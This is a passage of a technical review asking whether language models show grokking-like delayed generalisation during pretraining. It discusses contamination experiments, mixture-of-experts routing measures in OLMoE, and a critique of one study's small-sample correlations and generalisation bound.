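Lv and colleagues' main setup used batches of 512 sequences of 1,024 tokens. For batches of this size, the formula predicts that induction heads would begin to form after about 780 steps, or 0.4 billion tokens. This extrapolates the formula to a different training setup, but the surge came at 15 billion tokens, well over 30 times as many. The surge may therefore mark when an existing mechanism became reliable enough for a difficult test, rather than when the model first learned to copy.

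The formula also predicts that doubling the batch size makes the heads start to form in about 23% fewer steps. Lv and colleagues found no clear change, but they measured success at the task, so the two results may be compatible.

Test length matters even in larger models. In *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026), ordinary models with 1.7 billion parameters got worse at copying a random sequence as the distance to the original grew, even within the length they had trained on. Repeating Lv and colleagues' test with 2, 10 and 50 sequences would show whether the surge comes earlier when the task is easier. If it does, the model doesn't grok copying at a single moment.

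### Planted facts and withheld questions

Researchers can avoid the problem of word frequency by controlling what the model sees. In *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, Chang, Park and colleagues (2024) continued pretraining OLMo checkpoints while inserting passages about invented people and places. They then tested the models on exact sentences from the passages, paraphrases of those sentences, and conclusions that required combining several sentences.

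The probability of the right answer rose on all three tests immediately after the model trained on a passage, then declined until the next exposure. Exact sentences gained most and combined facts least. When the inserted passages were paraphrases of one another, the gap between exact and paraphrased sentences almost disappeared. For single facts, the model therefore generalises somewhat as it memorises, starting from the first exposure. Chang and colleagues followed each model for only about 2,000 steps, so performance on the harder questions could still jump later, but the repeated decline between exposures makes this seem unlikely.

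#### Test questions memorised without a general gain

Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) ran a larger experiment in *Hubble*, training models with 1 and 8 billion parameters on 100 or 500 billion tokens. They inserted benchmark questions with their answers into the training text, and randomly assigned how many times each question appeared, from 0 to 256. They also trained matching models without the inserted material.

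Random assignment makes the seen and unseen questions equally difficult on average. This matters because comparisons between contaminated and clean questions are misleading when one group is harder, as *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (2026) showed using the same models.

In the models trained on 100 billion tokens, a single appearance raised accuracy on the inserted questions in three benchmarks. Accuracy on the withheld questions mostly did not improve compared with the matching models, and it fell on WinoGrande, a test of what pronouns refer to. Models also did worse on inserted WinoGrande questions presented in a new format than on questions they had never seen, apparently because they had memorised the wording without learning the task. Wei, Godbole and colleagues suggest that a handful of examples is too few for a model to learn a general skill.

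Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025), in *Train Once, Answer All*, ran ten experiments within one pretraining run of 210 billion tokens. A model with about 1.5 billion parameters scored about 1 percentage point higher on questions inserted four times in the training data than on withheld ones, and 19 points higher on questions inserted 144 times. As training went on, the model also forgot much of what it had memorised. Zhang and Emami (2026), in *Memory Dial*, changed the training objective to strengthen memorisation, and accuracy rose on the inserted questions but stayed roughly flat on the withheld ones. They compared models trained with different amounts of pressure to memorise, so their curves don't show the effect of longer training.

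Training on problems that share a rule can have different effects from training on individual test questions. Bordt and Pawelczyk also replaced 0.09% of the training text, about 180 million tokens, with artificial school mathematics problems. The model became much better at such problems and slightly better at ones with more steps than any it had trained on. They report only the finished model's accuracy, so it is unclear whether success on the longer problems came late in training.

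In *Hubble*, the inserted material appeared only in the first quarter of training for one model with 1 billion parameters, and the model had forgotten it by the end. Wei, Godbole and colleagues released their checkpoints, so other researchers could plot accuracy on the withheld questions throughout that run. If accuracy rose long after the last insertion, but not in the matching model trained without insertions, that would be much better evidence of delayed generalisation than any lag measured in an ordinary pretraining run.

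#### Late generalisation without new facts

A small experiment by Krishnan, Reddy and Mosbach (2025), in *Not All Data Are Unlearned Equally*, comes closer to grokking in the strict sense. They trained language models with 20 to 210 million parameters for 100 passes over 10,000 invented biographies. The training data also included questions and answers about half of the people. The other half appeared only in the biographies, so the models had to generalise to answer questions about them.

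The models scored about 99% early in training, both on completing biographies and on the questions in their training data. Scores on the withheld questions kept rising for much longer and levelled off at around 80%. The models learned fastest to answer questions about people whose biographies appeared ten times as often, although the final scores were similar across groups.

The training data included no new facts during the delay, so the models must have become better at using what they had already stored. However, Krishnan and colleagues describe a steady increase, whereas grokking is abrupt. Training for 100 passes over a small, uniform dataset is also very different from ordinary pretraining.

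## Changes inside the model as evidence of late generalisation

Benchmark scores can't show whether a model is reorganising what it has already learned or still learning from new text. Internal measurements might. In models trained on modular addition, they revealed a general solution forming before accuracy jumped. Li and colleagues looked for a similar internal change in OLMoE by tracking which experts processed each text.

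### Routes through the experts

In each of OLMoE's 16 layers, a set of weights called the router scores 64 experts for every token, and only the eight highest-scoring experts process it. To describe a whole text's route, Li and colleagues averaged the routing weights over its tokens, then listed each layer's experts in descending order of average weight until the list accounted for 70% of the total. The text's pathway consists of these lists joined in order.

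Their first measure is the edit distance between two pathways, the fewest insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one into the other. Suppose that a model has three layers and two texts take these routes:

| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 3, 1, 5 | 2, 7 | 4 |
| Text B | 3, 5 | 2, 7 | 4, 6 |

Deleting expert 1 from the first layer of A and inserting expert 6 in the third gives B, so the distance is 2.

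Li and colleagues store each pathway as a string such as "3,1,5-2,7-4" and seem to have measured the distance between pathways in characters rather than experts. The single-layer distances they plot are at most about 16, which could add up to only about 256 over 16 layers, but their whole-pathway distances are mostly above 500. In characters, the distance in the example is 4, because the commas count too. Replacing expert 12 with expert 13 would then count as one edit and replacing it with expert 40 as two, although the numbers are arbitrary labels. This makes the measure noisier but wouldn't create a trend by itself.

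The second measure, pathway consistency, follows a single text from layer to layer. The router scores each expert using a vector of weights. Averaging these vectors, weighted by how much the text uses each expert, gives the text's routing embedding $e_{i,\ell}$ in layer $\ell$. Li and colleagues compare neighbouring layers by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones:

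$$C_i = 1 - \frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L-1}\frac{\cos(e_{i,\ell},\,e_{i,\ell+1})}{\max_{\ell}\cos(e_{i,\ell},\,e_{i,\ell+1}) + \epsilon},$$

where $L$ is the number of layers and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero.

With three layers and similarities of 0.8 and 0.4 between consecutive layers, $C_i$ is $1 - (1 + 0.5)/2 = 0.25$. If the first similarity drops to 0.4, $C_i$ becomes 0, the value for perfectly smooth routing, even though the first two layers have become less alike. This happens because the formula divides by the text's own largest similarity, so $C_i$ measures how even the transitions are rather than how smooth they are.

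The sign of $C_i$ is also a problem. By Li and colleagues' formula and description, a higher $C_i$ means more erratic routing, but they also report that consistency increases during training and correlates positively with accuracy. Taken literally, this would mean that routing became more erratic as the model improved, the opposite of their conclusion. They probably reversed the sign before calculating the correlations, but they don't mention doing so. They also appear to have swapped the scales of the two measures in one plot, where "distance" runs from 0.30 to 0.32 and "consistency" from 680 to 690. The raw values of $C_i$ would show whether it rose or fell.

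### Strong correlations from few checkpoints

Li and colleagues report that edit distance was low early in training, rose as the model memorised texts, and fell after the loss on those texts had settled. The fall was steepest in the early layers, but the distance rose in the last layer. They interpret the overall fall as a move towards computations that related texts share, which would explain how the model could improve on test questions without its training loss falling.

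They then correlated both measures with benchmark accuracy across checkpoints:

| Measure | Mathematics | Code | Commonsense | Chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit distance | −0.95 | −0.93 | −0.98 | −0.93 |
| Consistency | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Training loss | −0.04 | −0.07 | 0.64 | 0.79 |
| Validation loss | 0.48 | 0.55 | −0.58 | −0.33 |

Loss should fall as accuracy rises, so a useful loss measure would correlate strongly and negatively with accuracy. Li and colleagues conclude that developers could use routing to monitor generalisation from training data alone, without fine-tuning or benchmarks.

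However, they included only the checkpoints after accuracy had begun its sustained rise. This leaves out the change from flat to rising accuracy, which a monitor for grokking would need to detect. Developers would also need benchmark scores to know which checkpoints to include.

This selection also makes high correlations easy to get, because any quantity that rises steadily will correlate with any other. Suppose that seven successive checkpoints score 40, 47, 52, 58, 61, 66 and 68. Their correlation with the checkpoint numbers 1 to 7 is

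$$r = \frac{131}{\sqrt{28 \times 626}} \approx 0.99.$$

The checkpoint number therefore does as well as the best entry in the table, even though it contains no information about the model's internals. Loss is at a disadvantage in such a comparison because, under the memorisation rule, it has little trend that could correlate with anything.

#### How many checkpoints

Li and colleagues do not report how many checkpoints remained after this selection, but their rank correlations offer a clue. Spearman's correlation depends only on the order of the values. If $n$ checkpoints are in perfect order except that two of them tie on one of the measures, it equals

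$$\rho = \sqrt{1 - \frac{6}{n^3 - n}},$$

which is 0.9487 for four checkpoints, 0.9747 for five and 0.9856 for six. These are the values that Li and colleagues report, apart from the sign. Both routing measures have 0.9487 in mathematics and chemistry and 0.9747 in commonsense, and consistency has 0.9856 in code. Ten checkpoints without ties could not produce 0.9487, because the nearest possible values are 0.9394 and 0.9515.

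The most likely explanation is that each correlation comes from only four to six checkpoints. This is an inference, and other patterns of ties are possible. For example, five checkpoints with two tied pairs would also give 0.9487. In the code domain, the rank correlations for loss are consistent with five checkpoints and those for routing with six, so Li and colleagues may not have compared the measures over the same period.

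With four checkpoints and one tie, a measure that ranked the checkpoints at random would match their order by accuracy one time in 12, or one time in six if a perfectly reversed order also counted. The training loss in chemistry also shows that such a match is weak evidence. Its rank correlation with accuracy is 0.9487, as strong as that of either routing measure, but in the wrong direction, with higher loss accompanying higher accuracy.

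The correlations from Li and colleagues' second model, which has 55 million parameters, have the same weakness. Li and colleagues evaluated ten checkpoints, but all the rank correlations are multiples of 0.1, as they would be for five checkpoints without ties. Some of these values, such as 0.8 and −0.9, are impossible with ten untied checkpoints.

A more demanding test would compare changes between checkpoints instead of levels. In the made-up example, accuracy rises by 7, 5, 6, 3, 5 and 2 points from one checkpoint to the next. The checkpoint number always rises by 1, so it cannot be used to predict which gains will be large. If edit distance fell most in the intervals when accuracy rose most, that would be evidence of a closer link between the two. OLMoE has enough public checkpoints for such a test.

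### Other reasons for routes to converge

Li and colleagues checked whether routing had become more uniform for all texts by measuring the routing distance between mathematical texts and code. This distance fluctuated without a consistent fall. That is useful evidence that the change did not affect every pair of texts equally, though it covers only one pair of domains.

The plotted values make the control less convincing. Distances between mathematics and code range from roughly 515 to 545, compared with 520 to 550 within mathematics and 505 to 530 within code. The routes for two mathematical texts therefore seem to differ about as much as the routes for a mathematical text and a program. If each domain had developed its own shared routes, distances within a domain should be clearly smaller than distances between domains. The distances between domains also fluctuate about as much as the distances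 within domains change.

Another possible cause is that routing became more concentrated. If a few experts receive most of the weight, fewer are needed to reach the 70% cut-off, so the pathways get shorter and the distance between them falls even if the texts share no more experts than before. Pathway length does affect distance, since raising the cut-off from 50% to 80% nearly doubled the distances in chemistry.

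Li and colleagues tested this using routing entropy, which is high when the weight is spread evenly over the experts. Across 141,530 pairs of texts, entropy had a correlation of only 0.24 with edit distance, so it accounted for about 6% of the variance. They conclude that it is unlikely to explain the fall. But most of the variance may be between different pairs at the same checkpoint, whereas the fall is a small change in the average over time. Suppose that distances have a standard deviation of 50 within each checkpoint, and that the checkpoint averages have a standard deviation of 10. A factor that explained the whole change over time would then account for only

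$$\frac{10^2}{50^2 + 10^2} \approx 4\%$$

of the variance. A correlation of 0.24 is therefore compatible with entropy explaining the trend. Dividing each distance by the length of the pathways would address the problem more directly.

The most informative control would be the texts that never counted as memorised. If their routes converged at the same steps, memorisation could not be the reason. Plotting both edit distance and consistency for every group of memorised texts would also help. Li and colleagues show edit distance only for the groups memorised by steps 125,000 and 245,000, and consistency only for those memorised by steps 490,000 and 615,000. If memorisation triggers the change, the change should start later in the groups that the model memorised later.

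Experiments that change the routes would give stronger evidence than observing them. *From Approximation to Emergence* recommends such interventions for testing any internal variable proposed to explain an abrupt gain. Li and colleagues cite studies, including some of their own, in which encouraging similar routes for related texts improved finished mixture-of-experts models. Those results suggest that shared routes can help, but not that they caused a delayed gain during OLMoE's pretraining.

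### The generalisation bound

Li and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the error of a one-layer mixture-of-experts model. The proof starts from a measure of how similar two inputs $x$ and $x'$ are to the model:

$$\Theta(x, x') = \sum_j g_j(x)\,g_j(x')\,K_j(x, x').$$

Here $g_j$ is the routing weight of expert $j$, and $K_j$ measures how far training that expert on one input would change its output on the other. Two inputs are similar if they use the same experts and those experts treat them alike. Let $H$ be the matrix of similarities between all $n$ training examples, and $\mu_i$ its eigenvalues, which measure its strength in different directions. The effective dimension is

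$$d_{\text{eff}} = \sum_i \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + \lambda},$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of regularisation. With probability $1 - \delta$, the error $\mathcal{E}$ satisfies

$$\mathcal{E} \le \frac{C_1\lambda^2}{n}\,y^{\top}(H + \lambda I)^{-2}y \;+\; \frac{C_2\,\sigma^2}{n}\big[d_{\text{eff}} + \log(1/\delta)\big],$$

where $y$ is the vector of training labels, $\sigma^2$ is the noise in them, and $C_1$ and $C_2$ are constants.

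Structured routing should lower $d_{\text{eff}}$ by concentrating $H$ in fewer directions. With $\lambda = 1$, eigenvalues of 3, 3 and 3 give an effective dimension of 2.25, while 9, 0 and 0 give 0.9. But the same change can increase the first term of the bound. If the labels have a component of size 1 in each direction, $y^{\top}(H + \lambda I)^{-2}y$ rises from 0.19 to 2.01. Simpler routing improves the bound only if it preserves the directions that matter for the labels.

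The theorem also assumes that the routing never changes, whereas Li and colleagues explain grokking by changes in routing. Their measurements show that router weights change during training, and that the rate of this change drops more sharply from early to late training than it does for the expert or attention weights. Treating the routing as fixed at each checkpoint would still not meet the assumptions, because the theorem's experts start from random weights and stay close to them, while OLMoE's experts have been training alongside the router.

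Because the weights hardly move, the model's output is nearly a linear function of them. *From Approximation to Emergence* calls this the lazy phase of training and contrasts it with a rich phase, in which the network's internal features change to suit the task. If grokking is a transition from the lazy phase to the rich one, the theorem's assumptions rule out the transition it is supposed to explain.

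The bound also has no term for the training step. It describes the solution at the end of a regression, so it cannot predict a delay or a jump. It shrinks as the number of examples $n$ grows, but this is ordinary generalisation.

Li and colleagues also ran an experiment with a small model of 16 experts and 200 artificial examples. They froze the router at different random settings and found that settings with larger edit distances had larger effective dimensions. This supports using edit distance as a measure of complexity in that model, but the experiment did not train the router.

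### Early and gradual changes in dense models

Most language models with public checkpoints are dense, meaning that every token passes through all the layers' weights, so there are no differences in tokens' routes to track. Researchers have instead tracked the vectors these models use to represent words and texts.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) studied features much like those in the modular addition network. Language models represent numbers partly by repeating patterns with periods of 2, 5 and 10. The researchers trained a 300-million-parameter transformer on about 9.4 billion tokens in a single pass, and measured the strength of these patterns and how well a simple classifier could read a number's remainder from its vector. Both increased smoothly, which Fu and colleagues contrast with the sudden change in grokking.

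The contrast is not decisive, because the modular addition network also changed smoothly inside, and only its held-out accuracy jumped. Smooth internal growth is compatible with grokking unless the model's answers also improve smoothly. Fu and colleagues also found that a pattern can be present without being usable. An LSTM, an older type of network, had a stronger period-10 pattern than the transformer, but the classifier could not recover the remainder from it.

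Abrupt changes occur in dense models, but mostly very early. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) finds that the main directions in Pythia's output weights moved most between steps 128 and 512. In *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) extracted interpretable features from 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models. Most features began to form around step 1,000, or 0.7% of the way through training, and their directions before and after that point were nearly unrelated. Some formed abruptly and others gradually. Features that help the model continue a repeated sequence mostly appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, so some internal changes come late, but they are spread over a long stretch of training.

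Internal change can also continue without a matching gain in performance. In *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), OLMo-1B's accuracy on subject–verb agreement mostly levelled off after 33 billion tokens, while its internal activations kept changing up to 3 trillion. Continued internal change after a plateau, as in OLMoE's routing, therefore does not by itself indicate that the model is about to generalise.

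#### Artefacts of measurement

Some of this later change may come from how it is measured. In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) trained simple classifiers on the activations of OLMo-2 1B at 37 early checkpoints. One classifier distinguished sentences such as "She betrayed the woman" from "She greeted the woman". Its accuracy levelled off near 95% by step 4,000, but the amount of noise needed to make it fail kept changing, falling from 18.3 at step 4,000 to 4.7 at step 36,000. After Reblitz-Richardson adjusted for the size of the activations, the figures were 13.8 and 15.0, so most of the apparent late change was a change in the activations' scale.

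Classifiers for single morally loaded or emotional words became accurate within one 1,000-step interval. Classifiers for distinctions that depend on several words took 3,000 to 5,000 steps. The change can therefore look abrupt or gradual within the same run, depending on what the classifier detects.

A sharp jump inside the model can also come from the way models turn scores into probabilities. With two options, a score gap that rises steadily through −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 gives one option probabilities of about 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. *Phantom Transitions in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026) traces an apparent phase transition during fine-tuning to a score gap that crosses zero smoothly in this way. The term "phase transition" is also loose, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* uses it for any qualitative shift in a model's behaviour or representations, without assuming that the shift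 is discontinuous or that behaviour and representations change together.

### A late rise in factual answers

The closest result to grokking in dense models comes from Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*. They measured the effective rank of a model's representations, which is roughly the number of directions in which the representations vary:

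$$\text{effective rank} = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variance in direction $i$. Two equal directions give an effective rank of 2, while a split of 90% to 10% gives about 1.4.

Across OLMo-2 and Pythia models, the effective rank collapsed at the start of training, then grew two- to threefold, and later shrank. In the Pythia models, memorisation peaked towards the end of the growth phase. Accuracy on TriviaQA, a test of factual questions, then rose suddenly, and Li, Agrawal and colleagues write that it "groks".

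This is grokking at most in the loose sense. The measure of memorisation is how closely the model's probabilities follow the frequencies of word sequences in the training text. About 72% of the matched sequences had a context of four tokens or fewer, so the measure mainly reflects common phrases rather than how well the model has stored particular texts. The training loss was still falling, and accuracy on SciQ, a multiple-choice science test, improved through both the growth and the shrinkage. The sudden rise on TriviaQA may therefore be partly due to scoring, because the model has to produce an answer instead of choosing one.

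Li, Agrawal and colleagues also reproduced all three phases in a simple linear model. The only conditions needed were that some classes were much more common than others and that the model had fewer dimensions than classes. The model learned to separate the common classes first and the rare ones later. When the researchers removed either condition, the late shrinkage disappeared. A model can therefore go through these phases by learning common tokens before rare ones, without replacing a memorised solution with a general one.

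They describe their findings as mainly correlational, and one of their interventions complicates the link between shrinkage and accuracy. The shrinkage concentrates variance in the dominant directions, yet removing the ten strongest directions from Pythia-1B barely changed its SciQ accuracy (83.8% to 84.9%), while keeping only those ten reduced it to 22.5%. Repeating the intervention on TriviaQA, with checkpoints from before and after the late rise, would test whether the dominant directions contributed to that gain.
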